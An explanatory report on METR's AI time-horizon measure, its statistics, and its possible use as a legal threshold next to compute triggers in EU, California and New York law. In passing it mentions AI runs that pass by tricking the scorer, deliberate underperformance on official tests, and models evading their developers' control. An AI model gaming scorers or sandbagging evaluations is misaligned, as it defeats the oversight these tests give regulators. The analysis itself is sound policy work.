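# Time Horizons as a Legal Threshold for AI Autonomy

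## What a time horizon measures

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete without help at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the same task. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded 50% time horizons for successive models: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT; 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023; 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025; and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

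A legislature might use time horizons to sort AI systems, leaving those with short horizons alone, requiring human supervision for those with longer ones and prohibiting those with the longest. No law in force appears to do this. Whether such a law could work well depends a good deal on how the horizons are measured.

Staff from another AI safety non-profit left to found METR in 2023. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, its goal was to give the public and policymakers a credible outside view of how fast AI was advancing. Philanthropies fund most of its work, and it accepts free computing credits, but no money, from the companies whose models it helps to test.

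Before 2025, researchers mostly tracked AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed, scored tests. Each benchmark has its own scale, and the best models soon reach the top of it, a problem called saturation, after which the scores no longer separate strong systems. Scores on one test also don't translate to another. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of an observer in 2013, who might have guessed the speech-recognition scores of 2015 but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. Measuring tasks by the time they take humans puts different tests on a common scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses this scale to place GPT-2, a 2019 model with a two-second horizon, on the same chart as o3, a 2025 model with a 110-minute horizon.

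### Timing people, then testing AI systems

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt its tasks while being timed. Each timed attempt is called a baseline. These professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems and work as fast as they can, but they start without knowing the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore likens a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, and warns that someone who already knew the project would probably need less time. On a small set of METR's own code changes, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

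The human time of a task is the geometric mean of its successful baselines, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the human time is two hours, where an ordinary average would give two and a half. METR excludes failed attempts. The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 baselines totaling 2,529 hours, and on the longer tasks only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Where METR has no usable baseline, it uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that this is the case for 29% of the tasks in the present collection.

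A language model by itself only produces text, so to test one, METR connects it to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step as an agent. METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold in trial runs on a separate set of tasks, then makes six independent runs at every task (eight was usual earlier). Each run has a time limit and a token budget, which is the maximum amount of text the model may process and produce. An automatic scorer marks the result, and METR converts any graded score to a pass or a fail using a cut-off that represents human performance. Reviewers also look for runs that passed by tricking the scorer. The time the AI took is not part of the result, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for 12 hours.

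### The curve and its formula

METR now has, for each agent, a few hundred tasks, each with a human time and a share of runs that passed. Through these points it draws a success curve, a line that gives the agent's chance of success at every human time. A METR research note of March 2026 sets out the equation:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

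Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For each agent, the fitting procedure chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* = σ(0) = 0.5, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

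An equivalent form is easier to think with. The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal (*h*/*t*) raised to the power β. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other reliability level, meaning the success rate at which one reads the horizon off the curve:

$$t = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At 80% the bracket is 1/0.8 − 1, or one quarter, and the 80% horizon is therefore *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

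An agent with *h* = 12 hours and β = 0.6 has an 80% horizon of 720 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) minutes, or about 71 minutes. The same test results therefore give a horizon of a day and a half of office work at 50% reliability, or a little over an hour at 80%. If β were 1, the 80% horizon would be three hours. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones for the models of their day, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. The gap here is tenfold because the curve is flatter.

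The rest of this agent's curve is below. The last two lengths are based on the usual 40-hour work week and 167-hour work month, as in *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026).

| Human time of the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 71 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |
| 167 hours | 17% |

The odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at 12 hours. Each doubling of task length divides the odds by about 1.5, so a system with a 12-hour horizon would still have a one-in-three chance of completing a week's work if the curve held that far out. This can't be checked against METR's data, because the task collection described in its March note has no task longer than 30 hours. METR also warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks. Even the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had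 a range of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee points out.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of similar length, and an agent's success rate can differ greatly from one task to another. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average is therefore a weak guide for a regulator who wants to know whether a system can do one particular dangerous task.

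Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, define the horizon relative to a specified population of tasks. The success curve gives the average chance of success on tasks from that population that take a human a given time, and the horizon at a success rate *q* is the human time at which the curve passes through *q*. A horizon therefore describes an agent on a particular population of tasks, and it can change with the population even if the AI does not. This happened in January 2026, when METR (2026) added and repaired tasks in its collection and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes the shifts mainly to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs.

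Time horizons also use human time as an imperfect proxy for difficulty. Kwa and colleagues found that models' average success fell steadily with the logarithm of human time, with a fit of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is strong for a single variable. But AI systems fail some tasks that people do in moments, such as simple spatial puzzles, and quickly do others that would take a person very long, as Toby Ord notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a curve that could bend, and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI systems than two-minute tasks. They estimate that a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. A legal limit between 2 and 30 minutes would therefore separate systems that differ very little.

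### The tasks

A task suite is a fixed collection of tasks used to measure a time horizon. METR's public figures up to the middle of 2026 are based on Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) breaks these down into 157 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning from a collection called HCAST, 66 software actions that take a person less than a minute, and five research-engineering problems from a collection called RE-Bench. The tasks fall into 79 families, groups of similar tasks whose results tend to rise and fall together. To keep large families from dominating the curve, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a task in a family of four counts half as much as one in a family by itself.

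The tasks vary widely in how long they take a person. Among the examples in Kwa and colleagues' paper, a three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A task of just under an hour is to work out from samples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs up to thirty times faster. The suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them when it released the suite.

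METR builds its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with a clear result that a program can check. This keeps scoring cheap and consistent but excludes much of what people do at work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November and added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one of the new tasks, models had to design tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The measure therefore now extends beyond the 228 tasks, which remain its best-documented version.

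METR treats a single task as a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split into independent parts. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is therefore a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people or copies of an AI system could each take one problem and finish within the hour. A search for a few facts scattered through ten million words can be divided in the same way. METR's typical long task is the repair of a complicated system in which each fix exposes a new fault, and the next step makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

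This determines which systems the rule would cover. A program that sorts a million customer emails does years of human work, but its time horizon may be a minute. A statute that referred only to "work that would take a person 1,000 hours" would cover that program and could miss an agent that spends the equivalent of one human week breaking into a single network. METR's definition would rank the agent above the program, but it depends on the word "trivially". Teams often divide large software projects among many people, which adds work in meetings and in fitting the parts together, and the definition doesn't specify how much added work makes a project a single task.

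### Hours as a legal unit

A legal threshold is a value of some quantity, written into a rule, at which the legal position changes. For example, a driver over the blood-alcohol limit commits an offence even if they handle the car well. Besides setting the value, lawmakers must name the quantity, specify how to measure it and who does so, and attach a consequence to exceeding the value. A rule for AI might forbid anyone to run a system without human supervision if its 50% time horizon on an official task suite exceeds a given number of hours.

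The analogy with blood alcohol is limited, because alcohol is in the blood whether or not anyone tests for it. Nguyen and Fithian stress that a time horizon, though expressed in hours, is a statistical estimate and not a direct measurement of a physical quantity. Two competent laboratories using different task suites could report different horizons for the same system without either making a mistake, so the rule would have to specify the suite as well as the threshold.

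Even so, time horizons appeal to policymakers because they are easy to explain. A minister can tell a parliament what it means for a machine to do a programmer's full day of work alone, and the parliament can argue about whether that is too much. The Epoch Capabilities Index, another measure of AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score. Nguyen and Fithian note that this makes it broader, but the score is not tied to any outside reference, and few voters could say what a limit of so many index points would permit. METR's time-horizon chart has already reached well beyond specialists. Nguyen and Fithian credit it with helping to prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders, among others.

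Developers use this unit too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the company's internal research tasks by the hours of human work OpenAI estimates they need, and reports how often its agents complete them alone. Between March and October 2026, the rate for two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%. OpenAI also argues there that AI laboratories should have to publish indicators of this general kind, which would give a regulator a starting point.

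Hours are a familiar unit, but a time horizon is also easy to misread. METR's list of frequent questions rejects three interpretations: that the horizon is how long an agent can act by itself, that a two-hour horizon covers all intellectual work a person can do in two hours, and that an eight-hour horizon would mean the automation of every job. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls the time-horizon chart one of the clearest ways of conveying AI progress but objects that it measures performance on benchmarks, which he finds far ahead of performance on real work. OpenAI's figures partly support him, though they come from different tasks and models. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents were still failing at more than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks, eight months after the release of a model whose horizon METR estimated at 12 hours.

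## The legal job the threshold would do

A limit in hours has no legal effect until a law attaches a consequence to crossing it. The mildest consequence is a duty to test the system and report the results. A licensing requirement goes further by letting the system run only with official permission and on conditions, and a ban stops it altogether. Lawmakers could also make the time horizon one of several factors that officials weigh, so that crossing a set number of hours would not trigger a consequence by itself. They should choose among these options before debating the number of hours, because the consequence determines how accurate the measurement must be and how early it must happen. For example, a test that is good enough to trigger a report may be too rough to justify taking a product off the market.

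### What triggers existing rules

Current laws on advanced AI mostly start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act uses it at two levels. At the lower level, a developer has duties if its model is "general-purpose". The European Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ operations as one sign of this, along with the ability to generate language, images or video and to do many different tasks competently, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A model trained with less compute can still qualify, and one trained with more can fall outside the category if it lacks "significant generality", a phrase the guidelines leave undefined.

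The upper level covers models with "systemic risk". AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* currently reserves it for models with "high impact capabilities" and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The EU standard is therefore relative to the frontier, whereas a limit in hours would be absolute. The Commission can also decide to place a model in this group, based on an overall assessment. The recital's criteria include the size of the training data, the number of users, the tools the model can use and its level of autonomy, for which the recital gives no unit or minimum.

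A time horizon could enter EU law through Article 51 without a new statute. The article allows regulators to assess capabilities with benchmarks and indicators, and it gives the Commission the power to add new ones. Under the recital, however, any such measure should strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Some preparatory work appears in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre published. One study in it proposes condensing many benchmark scores with principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of scores that best account for the differences between models. A time horizon could be one of the inputs, but the combined score would not be in hours, so the measure would lose much of its appeal to policymakers.

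California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has a simpler trigger. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The developer must publish basic information about the model when releasing it and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

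New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that the governor signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) has the same 10²⁶ trigger as California's act and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also adopts California's revenue test for deciding which developers count as large, replacing the earlier version's compute test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In a step towards licensing, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, which they must renew at least every two years.

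Both states include autonomy in their definition of the harm but not in the trigger. Their shared wording defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by evading its developer's or user's control, or by acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A regulator therefore has to consider autonomy to judge the risk, but two models trained with the same compute have the same legal status, even if one can act alone for a week and the other can only answer questions.

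Time horizons could gain legal force indirectly under these state laws. Each law requires large developers to define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities in a framework, and to comply with that framework. A company that wrote "a 50% time horizon of 40 hours" into its framework would be legally required to do what the framework prescribed when a model reached that threshold. But its competitors could choose another number, another task suite or no time horizon at all.

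### Keeping AI a tool

Some proposals go much further than disclosure and would ban building certain kinds of AI. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that governments should block systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but let developers keep building AI tools that don't combine all three. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, has drafted an international agreement to prevent its premature creation. Both proposals would be enforced largely through caps on computing power, although their purpose is to limit capability. A law that applied Aguirre's definition directly would need a way to decide how much autonomy counts as high, and a time horizon is an obvious candidate.

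Defining autonomy in words instead can work badly, as *New York Assembly Bill A03356* (2025) shows. The bill would license "high-risk" advanced AI systems and prohibit certain others. It defines an advanced system as software that "autonomously performs functions traditionally requiring human intelligence", which would cover a chess program. It then classes systems as high-risk by their use, such as controlling vehicles, running a power supply or scoring people's credit. These definitions don't distinguish a program that makes one narrow decision from an agent that can plan and carry out a month of work.

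The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, came closer to proposing a threshold in hours. Its note *The Rapid Rise of Autonomous AI* (2025), published the same month METR introduced the measure, links AI that can handle tasks of four hours or more to heightened security risks. The Center argues that from about 12 hours, systems might plan and carry out strategic action with limited human oversight. The note recommends safeguards but attaches no legal consequence to either figure, and gives no evidence that risk rises at those lengths in particular. If Congress had banned systems that reached 12 hours, the ban would have applied within a year of the note's publication, since METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

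Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that a sliding scale of autonomy misdescribes the technology. They compared eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and objected to nearly all of their definitions. On their account, a model becomes an agent when someone gives it access to tools and puts it in a loop in which it acts, observes the result and acts again. A small, old model in such a loop, with permission to change a database, therefore has a great deal of agency, while a huge model that only writes text has none. They conclude that rules should address the loop, the permissions and the surrounding software, which a person controls.

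Osmond and Jego are right about permissions, and a time horizon can't replace rules on what an agent may touch. But their objection to scales is weaker than they think. Some systems that run in a loop fail at anything longer than a few minutes of human work, while others finish a day's worth, and that difference matters to anyone worried about unsupervised cyberattacks. They also describe how easily a business can take a freely available model, wrap it in a standard loop and connect it to a live database. If adding the loop is that easy, it is reasonable for a law to measure what the model could do inside one, even when the developer sells it as a chatbot.

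A horizon would still be a poor guide to most of the harms that AI law deals with. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Act does not define an agent, and argues that an agent's legal treatment depends on its field, its actions and the people whose rights it affects. The paper classifies an agent that screens job applications as high-risk, while one that writes and deploys code mainly faces transparency duties and product-security rules. A time-horizon rule would reverse this order, because a recruiter reads each application in minutes, however many there are, whereas a software project can be a single task of many hours. A limit in hours would have to supplement rules about use, covering dangers that come from long, independent action.

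### Comparing it with training compute

Training compute already serves this purpose, so a legislature needs a reason to add a time horizon or use one instead. California law lists some criteria for judging a threshold. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53, and must consider whether a developer can know before training that the law will apply, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

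A compute threshold can impose duties before there is a model to test, because a developer chooses the size of a training run in advance. SB 53, for example, covers anyone who has started training a frontier model and "intends to use" enough compute. A time horizon can be measured only once evaluators have tested a working model with a scaffold. Developers could forecast it from past trends, but a licence to train would then depend on a forecast. The recital to the AI Act says that people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market. A horizon rule is therefore better suited to deployment, or to a company's internal use of a finished model, than to training. Even then, a model could cross the threshold without its developer changing it, if someone else released a better scaffold.

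Compute is also much cheaper to check. The developer adds up its operations, and a regulator compares the total with records of chips and running time. The total can be hard to calculate, since the EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Measuring a horizon takes far more work. Testing one system on METR's suite requires 1,368 runs, which reviewers must then check for cheating. The human baselines cost even more, though that expense is spread across every system tested on the suite. A horizon is easier to verify independently, however, because an outside laboratory with access to the model can repeat the whole test, while an outsider checking compute relies largely on the developer's records.

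The main argument for time horizons is that they are more closely tied to the danger than compute is. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst et al., 2026) explains that regulators turn to compute because a general-purpose model has no single use that a rule could address. That leaves technical properties that are easy to define and measure but often poor indicators of harm. A time horizon at least describes work that a system has completed. Of the three routes to catastrophe in the state laws, it is directly relevant to unsupervised crime and escape from control, since both could take a long series of steps. It is much less relevant to weapons advice, since a model might give a dangerous answer in a single exchange.

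Wang and colleagues also doubt capability tests, finding the link between benchmark results and performance on particular real-world tasks "often quite tenuous". They would rather regulate uses and impacts and keep technical proxies to a minimum. Their doubt about benchmarks applies to any time horizon measured on tidy, automatically scored tasks. It is a stronger objection to a law that would treat the horizon as proof of danger than to one that uses it to decide which systems deserve a closer look.

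A compute threshold looks weakest against evasion. Through distillation, a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get similar abilities with far fewer operations. As first signed, New York's RAISE Act also covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amending bill's definition of a frontier model has no such clause. A distilled model that stays below 10²⁶ operations could therefore escape both state laws however long its time horizon, while a test of the model itself would catch it.

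Developers normally want high benchmark scores, but a legal limit on time horizons would give them a reason to want low ones. A company could submit its model with a clumsy scaffold, ask for a small token budget, or train the model to do badly on the official tasks. The temptation grows with the severity of the consequence. Few companies would spoil their own results to avoid writing a report, but more might do it to avoid a ban on their main product.

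These strengths and weaknesses suggest using the two measures in sequence. Before training, compute would determine which developers must submit their models for testing, and the measured horizon would determine what happens afterwards. The first stage would still miss distilled models unless the law named them, as New York's once did.

### The cost of being wrong

Any test will misclassify some systems as above or below the limit. How serious either mistake is depends on the consequence the law attaches to exceeding the limit.

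| | Ban | Duty to test and report |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrongly caught** | Users lose a useful system and its developer may lose most of its income | The developer does some unnecessary testing and paperwork |
| **Wrongly cleared** | A system that the law meant to stop goes into use, apparently with official approval | The government gets no early warning, though other rules still apply |

A reporting requirement adds little burden, partly because developers already do much of the work. Under SB 53, a company complies with the transparency rule if it includes the required information in a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model. A state that mistakenly required a few extra system cards would do little harm.

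A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the chance, given the test result, that a system really is over the limit. Suppose that wrongly catching a system costs *C* and wrongly clearing one costs *D*. Applying the rule then has an average cost of (1 − *r*)*C*, and leaving the system alone has an average cost of *rD*. Applying it is the better choice when

$$r > \frac{C}{C + D}$$

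Suppose, using invented numbers, that a needless report does 1 unit of harm and a missing one does 19. The government should then demand a report whenever there is more than a 5% chance that the system is over the limit. If a needless ban does 100 units of harm and a missing one does 300, the ban should apply above 25%. The expected loss at these borderlines matters more than the difference between the percentages. Exactly at the borderline, even the best choice has an expected loss of about 1 unit under the reporting rule and 75 under the ban. Moving the limit or adding a margin around it only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. Because both mistakes are very harmful under a ban, the only real remedy is a more accurate test.

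METR's estimates are not yet accurate enough to determine whether a model is lawful. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated range of 5 to 66 hours. A reporting duty that began at four hours would have covered it anywhere in that range, but whether a ban at 24 hours applied would have depended on which part of the range was right. GPT-5's estimate passed three hours only when METR revised the task suite, so a three-hour limit would have made the same model illegal in January after it had been lawful in December.

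Wrongly clearing a system can also do harm by giving its developer a way to deflect scrutiny. Osmond and Jego argue that definitions reserving the word "agentic" for the most elaborate systems create a safe harbour for simpler agents that are already risky. A numerical limit could be used in the same way. A developer whose agent measured 11 hours under a 12-hour limit could present the result as evidence that the agent was safe, when the test had only shown that it was slightly worse at long tasks than an agent at the limit.

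Lawmakers can reduce the harm from both kinds of mistake by making them easier to correct. The AI Act has a procedure for correcting each kind. A developer whose model has been designated can ask the Commission to reconsider, and the Commission can designate a model that fell below the compute figure, including after an alert from its scientific panel. The New York licensing bill would let officials suspend a licence at once in an emergency, if proceedings followed promptly. An automatic ban at a fixed number of hours would have no way to correct either kind of mistake unless the legislature added one.

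## Which horizon length corresponds to which danger

A legislature that sets a limit at 40 hours has to explain why a 40-hour horizon is dangerous when a 20-hour one is tolerable. The clearest test case is the automation of AI research. If AI systems could carry out long research projects by themselves, AI companies might improve their models faster than governments, or the companies' own safety staff, could respond. The evidence on this grew quickly in 2026 and supports a broad range of horizon lengths much better than any single number.

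### From long tasks to faster progress

According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, AI agents may match human researchers on challenging, months-long research projects in under a decade if recent trends hold. Companies could then hand such projects to AI. Some economic models predict that, as a result, many years of progress at the current rate would take only months.

The rise in measured horizons supports the claim that AI systems will handle longer tasks, but only for work that a program can score. A system might be able to spend a week repairing software and still be unable to decide which experiments are worth that much time.

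Evidence also suggests that companies delegate more as horizons grow. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the amount of code its engineers produced stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when its Claude models started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 when the models began to work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

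Writing more code is also different from doing more research. An analysis that METR (2026) published in July shows how much this matters. A researcher's output of code depends on how fast they produce it and how long they spend on it:

$$\text{change in code output} = \text{change in code per hour} \times \text{change in hours spent coding}$$

An eightfold rise in lines of code written has at least two possible explanations, and we can't tell from the line count which is right. If code can't replace the rest of a researcher's work, such as thinking and planning, AI must have made coding at least 23 times faster. Researchers would then have cut their coding time to about a third and spent the freed hours on their other work, raising their overall productivity to 2.75 times what it was. If code can easily replace other work, AI has made coding only 4.2 times faster, and researchers have nearly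 doubled the time they spend on it.

A similar problem arises in getting from delegated work to faster progress. Suppose AI can do a fraction *f* of the work in a research project, and does it *s* times faster than people, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If AI takes over half of the work, the project can at most double in speed, even if AI does its half instantly. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over at least 90% of the work. A time horizon gives some idea of which tasks AI could take over, but it doesn't give their share of the work, because that also depends on how much of a laboratory's time goes into judgement, meetings and waiting for experiments to finish.

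Direct measurements of the speed-up are weak. METR's trials found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source developers, while newer ones made developers faster. However, METR (2026) considers the trial method unreliable because some developers refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study, so the true gain was probably larger than the raw data suggest. Surveys probably overstate the gain. When METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools changed the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, and the median for speed was 3 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

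### Danger levels in hours

Forecasters have nevertheless named horizons at which they expect trouble. The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI-driven research leads to AI that humans can't control. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling METR's series "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The group forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", a system that can do all of an AI company's programming. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, used to assume this would require a horizon of three years. In April 2026 he cut that to one year.

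He lowered the danger level from 6,000 hours to 2,000, or from about three working years to one. Newsroom America reports that horizons double every four months on METR's original chart. At that rate, AI would reach the lower level about six months sooner. Both levels are far longer than the longest task in METR's suite.

The danger levels that people have proposed are very far apart:

| Human task length | Proposed by | Expected consequence |
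|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Center for AI Policy | Heightened security risks |
| 12 hours | Center for AI Policy | Strategic action with limited human oversight |
| Several hundred hours | METR | AI matches researchers on months-long projects, and progress may speed up dramatically |
| 2,000 hours | Kokotajlo, since April 2026 | AI does all of a company's programming |
| 6,000 hours | Kokotajlo, before April 2026 | AI does all of a company's programming |

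The figures differ partly because they concern different consequences. Some security risks may well start before AI can automate a whole profession. But a legislature can't average these figures, and it would be a mistake to pick the largest on the grounds that research becomes dangerous only once AI can do all of it.

METR raised this problem in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. The most capable model covered was Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully, a period that a limit based on full automation would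 miss.

METR also does not treat a single model's test results as sufficient evidence of danger. It assessed the risks of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before the model's release in November 2025. In the same month, METR (2025) announced regular assessments of whether each company as a whole might lose control of its AI. These would combine capability tests with real-world effects, extrapolation and information METR requests from the company.

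### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has since studied research acceleration from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, after work that ran from 12 August to 29 October. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, records of AI use, and about 15 interviews. It refused a few of their data requests. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

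METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and they limit the claim to well-specified tasks.

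METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

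The benchmark evidence is more fragile than the headline suggests. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The lower figure might mean that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, or that its models were less tuned to the tests. Toby Ord also reaches 1.4 by a different route. According to Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host for the non-profit 80,000 Hours, he argues that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Without the jump, the trend is less steep.

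Ord's objection applies to the evidence that the public can see. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were the part Anthropic let it publish. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed the company to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose only that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

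In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, but it can't be the basis for a legal threshold, because a court reviewing a decision to restrict a company would need to see the evidence, even if only in private.

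Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and much less through work it did entirely by itself. Most of the acceleration therefore came from assistance, which a time horizon doesn't measure. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without help, although researchers described early signs of such contributions.

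### A threshold based on the pace of progress

Anthropic's own threshold is based on the pace of research, not hours. The company committed to certain precautions by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez describes these as making Anthropic's models much harder to steal and monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

This threshold has the advantage of naming the outcome people fear, but it leaves room for dispute near the line, as Anthropic's August 2026 risk report showed. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low,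 but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

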